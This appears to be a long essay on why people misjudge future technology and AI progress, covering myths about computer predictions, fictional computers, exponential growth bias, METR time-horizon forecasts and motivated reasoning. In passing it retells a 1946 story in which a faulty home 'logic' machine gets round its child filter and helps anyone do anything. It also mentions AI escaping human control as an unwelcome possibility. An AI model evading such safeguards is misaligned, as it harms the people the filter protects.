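Howard Aiken designed the Harvard Mark I, a huge electromechanical calculator that went into service in 1944. He is often quoted as saying that if a machine for solving differential equations had the same basic logic as one for making a department store's bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered." Paul Ceruzzi's *Reckoners* dates the remark to 1956, while Cook's *Differential Equations and Department Stores* (2021) dates it to 1955.

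Aiken's remark can sound ignorant, because Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that a single machine could in principle carry out any calculation that can be written as step-by-step instructions. Copeland (2004), in *Unfair to Aiken*, argues that critics overlooked the context of the lecture, which was about what worked well in practice. A scientist gives the machine a few numbers and asks for a long, complicated calculation, whereas a shop gives it thousands of prices and quantities and asks for a simple multiplication each time. A machine designed for the scientist might spend most of its time waiting for the shop's data. IBM sold separate computers for the two markets at the time, the 701 for science and the 702 for business.

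Aiken was therefore right about the machines of his day. But within a decade the coincidence had happened, when IBM announced the System/360, a single family of computers for both kinds of customer. Cheaper circuits had made it less wasteful to build a general-purpose machine, and customers could then write a new program instead of buying new equipment, an advantage Aiken had underestimated.

According to Times Higher Education's *Harvard pioneer of digital frontiers*, Howard Aiken foresaw that computers would become much smaller. He is also supposed to have said that a handful of computers would serve the whole United States. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documents confirming that he once said one or two would be enough, but he was referring to one special kind of use.

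### What Watson and Olsen said

The most famous underestimate of computers was probably made up. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five of them. The IEEE Computer Society lists the line as "probably apocryphal". In *Our Daily Bleg*, Shapiro, the editor of *The Yale Book of Quotations*, could trace it only to a 1981 book of misguided predictions. Sciencebase reproduces another version that dates the remark to 1958.

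IBM's explanation is that someone garbled a story that Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told at the shareholders' meeting of April 1953. IBM had shown its plans for the 701 to about 20 potential customers, expecting five orders, and got 18. It did underestimate demand, but only for one expensive model among those organisations, and it discovered the mistake by asking them. According to History of Computer Communications, customers still paid when costs rose and IBM doubled the monthly rent, which amazed the younger Watson.

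Ken Olsen, who founded the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, is said to have claimed in 1977 that nobody had any reason to want a computer at home. Lists such as USENIX's *Who said that?* and one at the University of Cape Town quote the line without a source and misspell his name. Unlike the Watson line, this one seems to come from something he said, at a meeting of futurists in Boston. Olsen later explained that he had meant a central computer that would run the house, controlling the lights and planning the meals, not a machine for a person to use. His explanation is plausible, since futurists often described such houses in the 1970s, but he gave it after the personal computer had succeeded. His company sold its machines to laboratories and offices and was late to enter the home market, so he may well have doubted that people would want either kind of computer at home.

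*A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reports that Kevin Maney, a biographer of Watson, checked about half a dozen quotations of this kind from the technology industry and found only one genuine. Anyone who learns the history of computing from lists of such quotations will think past experts were more foolish than they were.

### Smaller, cheaper and connected

People expected better computers. In 1949, *Popular Mechanics* noted that the ENIAC, an early American computer, had many thousands of vacuum tubes and weighed 30 tons, and suggested that future computers might still use tubes, but only 1,000 of them, and weigh 1.5 tons. Snopes observes that forecasters tended to expect bigger, faster and more powerful versions of the technology of their day, and missed that new ways of making computers would let almost every home and business own one.

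The computers people could see in the 1960s gave them little reason to expect pocket-sized ones. Atlas, one of the most powerful computers in Europe, arrived at its British laboratory in 1964 in 14 truckloads, according to Aldermary. It filled two floors and cost £2.5 million. Someone who had walked around it could easily picture a faster Atlas but not one that fit in a pocket, although engineers were already putting several transistors on a single chip.

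The computer also took over the work of other devices. Haigh and Ceruzzi (2021), two historians of computing, describe how it "dissolved" the insides of other technologies but often left their outward form unchanged. A modern camera still looks like a camera, but it contains a computer. People who thought of a computer as a separate machine for arithmetic had no reason to expect one inside a camera. They also had no reason to expect that people would talk to each other through computers, since nobody used a desk calculator for that.

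Some people still expected a great deal of computers. According to the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, writers had presented the computer as an imminent revolution ever since Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains* of 1949. Berkeley compared its importance to that of printing. A person could thus be right about the size of the change but wrong about its form, as Gates was about the internet.

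### Slide rules in space

Fiction provides a large record of how people pictured computers, but few science-fiction writers have claimed to predict anything, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Prediction*. A writer may also keep a familiar machine so that readers can follow the plot. Still, the writers were free to imagine anything, as Ward's students were, and they often departed just as little from what they already knew.

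*Future Reckoning* (James, 2025) collects examples of calculating devices in stories by three leading authors. In Robert Heinlein's *Starman Jones* (1953), astronauts navigate between the stars with a circular slide rule and books of tables. Isaac Asimov's *Second Foundation*, from the same year, features an "Analytical Rule" that is to the slide rule as a skyscraper is to a shack. John Wyndham imagined programs on punched cards in 2044, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* notes. In Heinlein's *The Star Beast* (1954), an official consults an encyclopedia whose machinery fills a building and whose staff of specialists feeds it facts. Cadenhead, in *Robert Heinlein's Encyclopedia of the Future*, compares it with Wikipedia, which ran on little more than a hundred machines when he wrote. Heinlein overestimated the machinery needed, though his specialists resembled Wikipedia's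 editors.

Writers could easily imagine small computers inside robots. *Computers in Fiction* (Franklin, 2000) describes two contradictory images from the 1940s and 1950s: the robot with a brain the size of a skull and the immense central machine with its panels and switches. Another experiment on imaginary aliens suggests a reason for the two images. Participants gave the creature a more human shape when the instructions said it had a trait that people consider central to being human, such as intelligence. Writers who thought of a machine as a thinker may have started from a person, while those who thought of it as a calculator may have started from laboratory equipment, and neither leads easily to a small desktop computer.

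Asimov came closer on size. According to Smithsonian magazine's *If Isaac Asimov Had Named The Smartphone*, he gave a character a pocket-sized calculating pad in a passage he dated to 1950, and used the phrase "pocket computer" in a 1959 story. The pad was only a calculator, though. In 1964 Asimov predicted the exhibits at a world's fair in 2014. *No Flying Cars Yet* (The Dish, 2014) quotes him as expecting computers to be much smaller but to serve as the brains of robots, such as a large, clumsy housemaid.

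### The people who came closer

In July 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush, who had built a famous calculating machine called the differential analyser, published *As We May Think*, an essay on how scientists could keep up with a flood of publications. It described the "memex", a desk with screens and a keyboard in which a person would store books and letters on microfilm. The reader could link any two documents and follow the trail again later, much as people now follow links on the Web. But Bush imagined the memex using parts he already knew. The desks were not connected to each other, so a reader who wanted to share a trail would have to photograph it and hand over the film.

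A few months later, Murray Leinster imagined connected machines in "A Logic Named Joe" (March 1946). He still assumed a giant machine, but people in the story use it from home over a wire. Every home has a "logic" with a screen and keyboard, linked to central stores of knowledge and recorded programmes. The narrator compares it to a television set with keys instead of dials. People use their logics to look things up, watch shows, talk to each other and run their charge accounts. A filter is meant to protect children, but one faulty logic causes trouble by getting round such limits and helping anyone do anything.

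Leinster had combined several familiar things, including the television, the telephone and the library. Most of the students in Ward's experiments seem to have altered known animals, but people can also join them together, as in a mermaid. Shen and Gil (2023), in *How to Build a Hybrid*, argue that such creatures challenge Ward's account because they don't derive from any single familiar thing, although people still follow regular patterns in assembling them. The "joymaker" in Frederik Pohl's novel *The Age of the Pussyfoot* (1965–66) is an especially clear hybrid. It combines a telephone, credit card, alarm clock, reference library and secretary, much as a smartphone does, and also includes a pocket bar.

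In *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor predicted that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face, and that communities would form around shared interests instead of locations. They had less to imagine because they had already seen groups share one computer from separate terminals, and had attended a meeting where participants worked through linked screens. Both men had also run the US Defense Department office that funded much of this research, and Taylor had started the ARPANET project there. Their own work helped make the forecast come true, an advantage that members of the public don't have.

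These writers all asked what people wanted to do, such as find a document or talk to a friend, before they asked what the machine could do. That seems to have helped them, but we remember them because they were right. Plenty of inventors must have combined a telephone with something that nobody wanted, and nobody has counted those failed hybrids. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), whose characters live alone in underground cells and talk through screens, suggests that knowing about computers could even make future ones harder to imagine. Forster wrote it before electronic computers existed, so he could not have started from the idea of a computer as a calculator.

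### Judging AI by the last version

People imagining AI in ten years also need a starting point, usually the last system they used. If it invented a quotation or drew a hand with six fingers, they may picture a future system with the same fault, as Stoll did with the Web's search tools in 1995. This habit could explain why the public's forecasts for software tasks imply rapid progress in 2026 and very little afterwards, but there are other possible explanations.

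Seeing a machine's faults affects whether people choose it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let participants tie their pay to either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the people. Because the model stayed the same, the experiment doesn't show that people expect a technology's faults to last.

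Starting from a familiar example can also make people expect too much. A chatbot writes fluently, and people who write fluently usually have common sense and some knowledge of the subject. Someone who pictures a human mind behind the text may trust the system with work it does badly. Whether people overestimate or underestimate AI in this way depends on whether they compare it to a clever person or a faulty product.

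People may also change their idea of intelligence when a machine succeeds. In 1820 the British inventor Robert Willis argued that a touring chess automaton must have a man hidden inside, because chess was "the province of the intellect alone". There was a man inside, as Franklin recounts. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and many people decided that chess was only calculation. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had already remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Similarly, arithmetic was mental work that people did for a living before 1940, but nobody now thinks a pocket calculator has a mind.

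Changing the definition of intelligence after a machine succeeds can be reasonable. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue showed that a program could win at chess without general intelligence. People had treated skill at chess as a sign of wider abilities, but the machine lacked them, so chess was a poor test of general intelligence. Changing the definition becomes an excuse when people do it after every success without naming any result that would change their minds.

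Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found some experimental evidence of a related habit in *The AI Effect* (2023). People who read about advances in AI rated distinctively human traits, such as having a personality, as more essential to being human than people who read about something else did. These readers were revising their idea of humanity, which people can do without expecting less of AI. Someone who decides that kindness matters more than chess may still predict correctly how well computers will play chess.

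### Does using AI change what people expect?

If people judge AI by an outdated or faulty version, frequent users of current systems should rate it higher. They did in YouGov's July 2026 poll, though perhaps only because people who are impressed by AI use it more. In the 2025 poll, young adults used AI more than the oldest group but expected less of it. The age groups also differ in many other ways, so use may still raise expectations, but not by enough to outweigh those differences.

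Belief in AI's abilities may not be the main reason people want to use it either. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who knew less about AI rated it as less capable but were more willing to use it, because it seemed magical to them. This is some evidence against the idea that people who rate AI as more capable use it more, though willingness to use AI is not the same as daily use.

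People who use a technology can still misjudge it. In an experiment METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they thought it had saved 20 percent, but the tasks on which AI was allowed took 19 percent longer. The group was small and the tools were those of early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how useful AI is now. But the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed even after using it at work on code they knew well.

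To find out whether using a current system changes what people expect of future ones, researchers would have to give the system to a random group of people for several months and compare their forecasts with those of people who went without it. Even after months of use, participants might learn what that system can do and still expect the next one to be only slightly better.

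## Misjudging exponential growth

People may expect next year's AI to be only slightly better than this year's because they are picturing the last system they used. They may also have noticed how fast AI is improving but miscalculated how far it will get in a year. Psychologists call this second mistake exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage.

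A deposit of $1,000 that earns 10 percent a year grows by $100 in the first year and by $110 in the second, because the first year's interest also earns interest. At that rate it doubles about every 7.3 years, however large it has become. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to the growth of epidemics, gives the example of a single drop of water in an empty Olympic swimming pool. If the amount of water doubles every ten seconds, the pool is only about 1.5 percent full after five minutes but overflows after six. Exponential growth can also be slow. A population that grows by 1 percent a year takes about 70 years to double.

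### A formula for the error

*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) describes the bias with a single number, θ. A sum P that grows at a rate i for t years becomes P(1 + i)^t, but a biased person perceives it as P(1 + i)^((1 − θ)t). The person makes no error if θ is 0, and answers as if only 70 percent of the time will pass if θ is 0.3.

The table shows this for $1,000 growing at 10 percent a year. For example, a person with θ = 0.3 estimates the value after 20 years to be what the money is actually worth after 14. The last column shows growth without compounding, which adds $100 every year.

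| Years | True value | Perceived value if θ = 0.3 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,594 | $1,949 | $2,000 |
| 20 | $6,727 | $3,797 | $3,000 |
| 40 | $45,259 | $14,421 | $5,000 |

With the same θ, the person's answer is a quarter too low after 10 years and more than two thirds too low after 40. A bias that hardly matters in a one-year forecast can therefore make a forecast for a generation ahead badly wrong.

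The formula describes people's answers but not how they reach them, since nobody deliberately shortens the time. It also fits some answers badly. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, tested a representative sample of Americans and found that three quarters gave exactly the right answer for a single period, when no interest has yet compounded. Under the formula, a biased person would be wrong even for one period. About a third of the sample ignored compounding entirely, as in the last column of the table, and no single value of θ reproduces that column.

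Levy and Tasoff proposed a different formula, in which people perceive the future value as P[(1 + αi)^t + (1 − α)it], as if part of the interest compounded and the rest did not. If α is 1, the person perceives growth correctly, and if α is 0, the person perceives growth as linear. After one year the formula gives the correct value whatever α is.

Carelessness alone doesn't explain these errors. Levy and Tasoff paid participants for accuracy and let them use calculators or ask friends, yet estimated that 96 percent underestimated compound growth to some degree. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reported a later laboratory study in which people were too confident that they could answer such questions, either on their own or with a spreadsheet, which may be why they don't look for help. Stango and Zinman found that households with a stronger bias borrowed more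 and saved less than otherwise similar ones, although some other difference between the households could explain this.

### How far off people are

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first well-known experiments on the bias in 1975. In one task, people saw a pollution index rise over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and guessed its value five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold each year, so the answer is about 22,000. In experiments of this kind, it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them didn't help.

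Wagenaar returned to these results in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978). People had continued the series at a constant rate that was much too low, typically equivalent to a θ above 0.8. With a θ of exactly 0.8, a person would continue the pollution series at about 22 percent a year and reach roughly 400. The numbers in the series are rounded, so 21,000 and 28,000 are both defensible answers, but 400 is far too low. But hardly anything in daily life nearly triples every year, so the task probably produced larger errors than people make with slower growth.

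Meikle varied the speed of growth in the third study of his dissertation. He told 455 Americans that a bank had given them $1 to deposit and would add a fixed percentage every year. Each participant saw one of six percentages and the balance after each of the first three years, then guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years without a calculator or scratch paper. The table gives the results for four of the six rates.

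| Yearly growth | Correct balance after 20 years | Guessed too low | Correct balance after 40 years | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45 | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | 79% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |

At 10 percent growth over 20 years, people's guesses were not clearly biased. If people had been equally likely to guess too low or too high, a split at least as uneven as the observed 61 to 39 would have occurred about one time in 19. At 50 percent growth over 40 years, everyone guessed too low, and the median guess of $135 missed by $11,057,197.

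Meikle concluded that people become less accurate as growth speeds up and the period lengthens. But he measured accuracy in dollars, so even someone who always guessed half the correct balance would seem to get worse as the balance grew. The share of people who guessed too low is better evidence. That share rose as the growth rate went from 10 to 50 percent, then stayed above nine in ten at higher rates. Participants earned only 20 cents for the study and may not have thought hard about a hypothetical bank. The question was also about money, so it can't show that people make the same mistake about AI.

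In the University of Kansas press release *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, about his later paper on the subject, Meikle asks whether the reader would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times. He gives the value of the penny as "more than 184 billion dollars," but the correct answer is 2⁶⁴ cents, or about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much. The digits are right, so someone probably wrote the wrong unit instead of misjudging the growth. The mistake was easy to miss because both amounts are too large for most people to have any feeling for.

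### A forecast from two AI models

METR's time horizons allow the same exercise with AI. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes at 50 percent success, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Suppose someone knew only these two figures and tried to predict the horizon of the best model in February 2026.

A person who assumes linear growth adds the same number of minutes each month. The horizon had grown from 3.5 to 60 minutes in a little over 23 months, or about 2.4 minutes a month, so this person would forecast about 87 minutes for February 2026. A person who assumes a constant doubling time would see that the horizon had grown about 17-fold, which takes roughly 4.1 doublings, or one every 5.7 months. There was time for two more doublings by February 2026, so this person would forecast about 240 minutes, or four hours.

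The measured value for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, was about 12 hours. The straight-line forecast of 87 minutes was too low by a factor of eight, and the exponential forecast of 240 minutes by a factor of three. Growth bias could explain why someone predicted 87 minutes instead of 240, but not why even the exponential forecast was too low.

All these measurements are uncertain. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The 12-hour figure includes this correction but the figures in the January table do not, so they are not strictly comparable.

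Small errors in the starting figure also grow in an exponential forecast. If the true horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 90 minutes instead of 60, a constant doubling time gives just over seven hours for February 2026, while a straight line still gives only a little over two. The seven-hour forecast is within the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6, so these three figures don't prove that progress sped up.

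Forecasters who agree that growth is exponential still have to choose a rate. METR's January table gave a doubling time of about 196 days for the period since 2019, but 89 days for the period since 2024. Starting from 60 minutes, the slower rate leads to about three and a half hours in just under a year, and the faster rate leads to almost 15 hours. Nobody in February 2025 could have known the faster rate, because METR calculated it partly from models that came out later.

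### Ways to reduce the bias

The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers study growth bias when it could affect people's health. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 students at Swiss universities in late March 2020, when Swiss schools and most shops were closed. The students read about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Some were told that cases grew by 26 percent a day, and others that they doubled every three days, which is almost exactly the same rate. Without a calculator, the students then estimated how many cases there would be after 30 days.

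The correct answer is about a million, because 30 days contain ten doublings, which multiply a number by 1,024. Of the students who saw the growth rate, 90 percent guessed too low, and their median answer was 15,000. Of those who saw the doubling time, 67 percent guessed too low, with a median of 256,000. In Stango and Zinman's formula, these medians correspond to a θ of about 0.6 for the growth rate and 0.2 for the doubling time. A person's θ evidently varies from question to question.

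The bias was smaller when the disease grew more slowly. At 9 percent a day, the correct answer was about 13,000, and the students' median answer was 5,000. Students who read that cases doubled every eight days gave a median answer of 15,000, which was slightly too high.

Asking about time instead of case counts helped even more. Some students estimated how many infections the country would avoid in 30 days if hand-washing and social distancing slowed the disease from the higher rate to the lower one. The correct answer was about 985,000, but the median estimate was 8,600 among students who saw growth rates and 82,000 among those who saw doubling times. Others estimated how much longer the country would have before it reached a million cases. The correct answer was 50 days, and the median estimate was 60 days with growth rates and 50 with doubling times.

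Knowing about the bias was not enough to prevent it. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), a second analysis of the experiment, reports that 83 percent of the students who saw growth rates believed that most other participants had guessed too low, though most of these students had done so themselves.

Describing the same change as a decrease may also help. For example, a company could report that the price of a calculation halves every two years, rather than that the number of calculations a dollar buys doubles. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people made much smaller errors with falling series than with rising ones. One likely reason is that a falling price can't go below zero, which leaves less room for error.

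Most of these experiments measured only numerical estimates. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) also measured whether people would support action. In its first study, Americans guessed how many coronavirus cases the country had had on each of the past five days. They underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent on average, because they guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, so arithmetic alone does not explain the error.

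In a second study, Lammers and colleagues warned some participants that many people wrongly assume linear growth, and told them that cases were doubling every three days. These participants estimated the growth more accurately than a comparison group and supported social distancing more. But the comparison group was not told the doubling time, so the warning may have worked by giving participants that information as well as by correcting their bias.

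Their third study avoided this problem by giving everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. Some participants directly estimated the number of cases 15 days later, while others first made four estimates at three-day intervals. The step-by-step group's final estimates were 173 percent higher, and that group was also more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. The evidence for the effect on support is modest, since in each of the two studies a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 50 if the treatment did nothing. Still, the result suggests that correcting a belief about growth can change which measures people support.

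Levy and Tasoff tried showing some of their participants a graph, but it made no difference to their answers. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in graphs. The participants extended straight trends precisely and with little bias, so people do not have trouble with every kind of trend.

AI progress can also be described by either a doubling time or a growth rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers in sustainability and economics, reports that the difficulty of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, or grows by more than 200 percent a year. If people judge AI's growth as they judge the spread of a disease, they should find it easier to extrapolate from the doubling time. This may not hold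 for AI, because people have seen a virus spread from one person to the next but have no similar picture of how a model improves.

### Why growth bias explains only part of the problem

O'Neill and colleagues argue that society may be misreading AI's exponential growth and so underestimating how fast and disruptive the change will be. This is plausible, but they do not test it. In the experiments on exponential growth, participants received a starting value and either a growth rate or the first few numbers in a series. Most people who form an opinion about AI have none of these. They have probably never seen a graph of time horizons, and they judge from the news, work or the last chatbot they tried. If they underestimate AI, it is probably not because they tried to continue a curve and got it wrong.

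The public's forecasts of time horizons don't fit the bias well either. Extending the public's LEAP forecast for 2026 in a straight line would put the eight-hour horizon in 2029, but the public expected it in 2037. They expected AI progress to slow down, whereas people who mistake exponential growth for linear growth would expect it to continue at a constant rate.

Whether growth is exponential also depends on what one measures. Meikle gives the example of a self-driving car that is 34 percent as capable as a human driver. He argues that anyone who expects steady yearly gains will think human ability is far off, although it is only one tripling away. But driving ability has no natural unit. A car that handles 34 percent of journeys safely might need a small improvement or a new design to handle the rest. A similar problem arises when O'Neill and colleagues describe AI systems as more than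 three times as capable each year. Their figure measures the length of the tasks that systems can complete, and a three-day task is not necessarily three times as hard as a one-day task. They acknowledge that it is not yet known whether the trend applies to real-world work.

Even a correct forecast of the time horizon would not be enough to predict how AI will change society, because that also depends on how people adopt it. If a model completes half of all day-long tasks, someone still has to check which ones it completed, and checking the work may take more effort than doing it.

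Exponential growth also ends. Schonger and Sele note that the familiar examples of it run up against some limit, so a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, may fit better over a long period. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year without limit, while another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they stand at 32 and 31, so someone who had measured them only until then could hardly tell them apart. After ten years they stand at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970.

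The United States had about 200,000 known coronavirus cases at the end of March 2020, and in the figures Lammers and colleagues gave their participants, cases doubled every three days. At that rate, there would have been 6.4 million cases by the middle of April, and every American would have been infected by early May. The actual number in mid-April was only about 640,000, partly because people stayed at home. A participant who did the arithmetic correctly would have made a much worse forecast than one who moderately underestimated the growth.

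### Schrittwieser and Ord on AI trends

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, published *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, an essay that compares the discussion of AI with the first weeks of Covid-19. In early 2020, he recalls, politicians and journalists treated a global pandemic as a remote possibility after the trend had made it obvious. He thinks people make the same mistake when they notice that AI can write programs but still makes errors, and conclude that it will never work at a human level. He based his predictions on METR's time horizons and on GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares AI with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. He predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts in many industries by the end of that year.

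In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays about AI and computing power, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord forecast "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because of cost. AI companies had recently made large gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that succeed. At first this used a tiny share of their computing power, so they could increase it tenfold for little money. Once it makes up a large share, another tenfold increase multiplies the whole bill.

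Both men understand compound growth, so neither can settle the matter by accusing the other of the bias. They disagree about whether the causes of the growth will last. Some figures that O'Neill and colleagues collected support Ord. The computing power used to train the leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, while the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At a six-month doubling, training power grows about 1,000-fold in five years. More transistors per chip would provide only about a sixfold increase in that time, so companies would have to get the rest mainly by buying more chips or running them for longer, which no company can keep doing indefinitely.

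Another of their figures supports Schrittwieser. The smallest model that can solve a given hard problem has been halving in size every three months, so companies can also make progress by using their computers better. These improvements could come faster if AI systems take over more of the research. But the easiest improvements may come first, in which case this trend would slow down as well.

Schrittwieser's first prediction came true early by the measure he used, when Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours at 50 percent success in February 2026. At 80 percent success, the longest horizon METR had measured by May was a little over three hours, so someone who takes a full day's work to mean reliable work could say he was wrong. He works for a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress, though that doesn't affect METR's measurements. These results don't count against Ord, who didn't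 expect a slowdown until 2027. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it will need longer tasks before its time horizons can show who is right.

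## Rejecting conclusions one dislikes

A person can correctly work out where a trend leads and still refuse to believe the result because it is unwelcome. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that leads to a preferred conclusion. It could explain why someone who accepts that AI is improving quickly doesn't accept that it may take his job or escape human control.

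### How wishes affect reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer, and draw the conclusion only if they succeed. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that a different wish would have led them to different ones. Students who want to do well at university, for example, may remember their past successes better than their failures. Strong evidence can still force people to accept a conclusion they dislike.

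In *How We Know What Isn't So* (1991), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich wrote that people ask whether they can believe a claim they like, but whether they must believe one they dislike. The second standard is much harder to meet, because almost any evidence has some weakness.

In one experiment that Kunda reviews, participants read about a study which found either that caffeine made a disease worse or that it held the disease back. Heavy caffeine users who read that caffeine was harmful, and light users who read that it was protective, found the study less convincing than the other participants did and listed fewer strengths in its methods. But they still rated the stronger parts of the study above the weaker ones, so they had thought about the evidence as well as resisting it.

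Heavy users may also have already believed that caffeine was harmless, which would have given them a reason to doubt a single study that contradicted them. In the 1970s, critics explained away much of the research on wishful thinking in this way. Kunda partly answered them in *Motivated Inference* (1987), where participants read in an article that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine doubted the article more than women who consumed little. Among men, who were not at risk, heavy and light users did not differ. If heavy users doubted the article because of their prior beliefs about caffeine, the men who were heavy users should have doubted it more too.

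Experiments with a tranquilliser also suggest that feelings influence people's conclusions. People who freely agree to argue for something they oppose tend to move their own opinion towards it, apparently to avoid feeling foolish. According to Kunda, they don't do this after taking a tranquilliser, which would be hard to explain if they were only drawing inferences.

Wanting to be accurate reduces only some errors. People who expect to justify their judgments to others think more carefully and rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. This doesn't help when they don't know a better way to reason, and Kunda lists the availability heuristic and hindsight bias among the errors that persisted even when people were motivated to be accurate. Someone who sincerely wants to know what AI will do may therefore still judge it by recent news.

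### Optimism about oneself and feelings about a technology

In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. In a second study, students listed the factors that affected their own chances of various events. When another group read these lists, its optimism shrank but did not disappear. Part of the bias thus seems to arise because people know why they themselves might avoid a divorce or a heart attack but don't think of the reasons other people might avoid one.

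Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that Weinstein's method can make people look optimistic when they aren't. Suppose five people in a group of 100 will get an illness, and everyone knows which five. Asked to rate their risk from −3 (far below average) to +3 (far above), the 95 healthy people might all answer −1 and the other five +3. Everyone has correctly said whether their risk is above or below average, yet the group's mean is −0.8, which looks like optimism. This problem is worst for rare events, and it matters for polls about losing one's job to AI.

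People can also let one overall feeling about a technology decide both how useful and how dangerous they think it is. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. Dangerous technologies that people keep using are generally useful, but someone who thinks nuclear power is very useful tends to think it is safe as well. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that students who had to judge risks and benefits quickly, with less time for analysis, were even more likely to combine high benefit with low risk, or the reverse. In a second experiment, participants read about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, and those who read that the risk was high tended to lower their estimate of the benefits, although the texts gave them no reason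 to do so.

The two theories predict different things about someone who dislikes AI. Motivated reasoning should make him doubt that AI will do much harm, because he doesn't want it to, while the affect heuristic should make him expect a lot of harm.

### Meikle's experiments on unwelcome forecasts

Meikle tested motivated reasoning about AI in the last three studies of his dissertation. He asked Americans to rate their agreement with various forecasts from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings.

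| Study | Unwelcome version | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, all 802 participants | Computers compared with humans: 4.29 | Computers compared with chimpanzees: 4.54 | 0.25 |
| 4, the 318 who chose the fastest growth | Humans: 4.31 | Chimpanzees: 4.89 | 0.58 |
| 5, 639 participants | Forecast with a bad consequence: 3.66 | Forecast alone: 4.16 | 0.50 |
| 6, 909 participants | Computers replace workers: 3.48 | Computers help workers: 4.09 | 0.61 |

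In Study 4, participants chose their own assumptions about how many times more intelligent humans were than computers, or computers than humans, and how fast computers improve, from 1 to 250 percent a year. Meikle then showed them what their two answers implied for 50 years later and asked whether they agreed. Someone who had put humans 1,000 times ahead and chosen 50 percent a year read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. Meikle reasoned that people don't mind computers overtaking chimpanzees, so lower agreement in the human version would be a sign of motivated reasoning.

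But computers that have overtaken humans have presumably overtaken chimpanzees too, so the claim about chimpanzees is easier to believe than the one about humans, whatever one wants to be true. Participants could allow for this by choosing a different starting point, but they had only six to choose from, and it isn't clear what "one million times more intelligent" means. As Meikle acknowledges, some participants may not have thought that the intelligence of computers and living creatures belongs on the same scale.

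Many participants also never read an unwelcome conclusion. At 1 percent growth a year, computers become only about 1.6 times as intelligent in 50 years, so participants who had rated humans far ahead of computers read that humans would stay far ahead. Only growth of 50 percent or more a year guaranteed that computers would overtake humans from every starting point. The difference between the two groups came almost entirely from the 318 people who chose such rates. Among the other 484 participants, the two groups differed by only about 0.03 points, assuming that similar shares of both groups chose the high rates.

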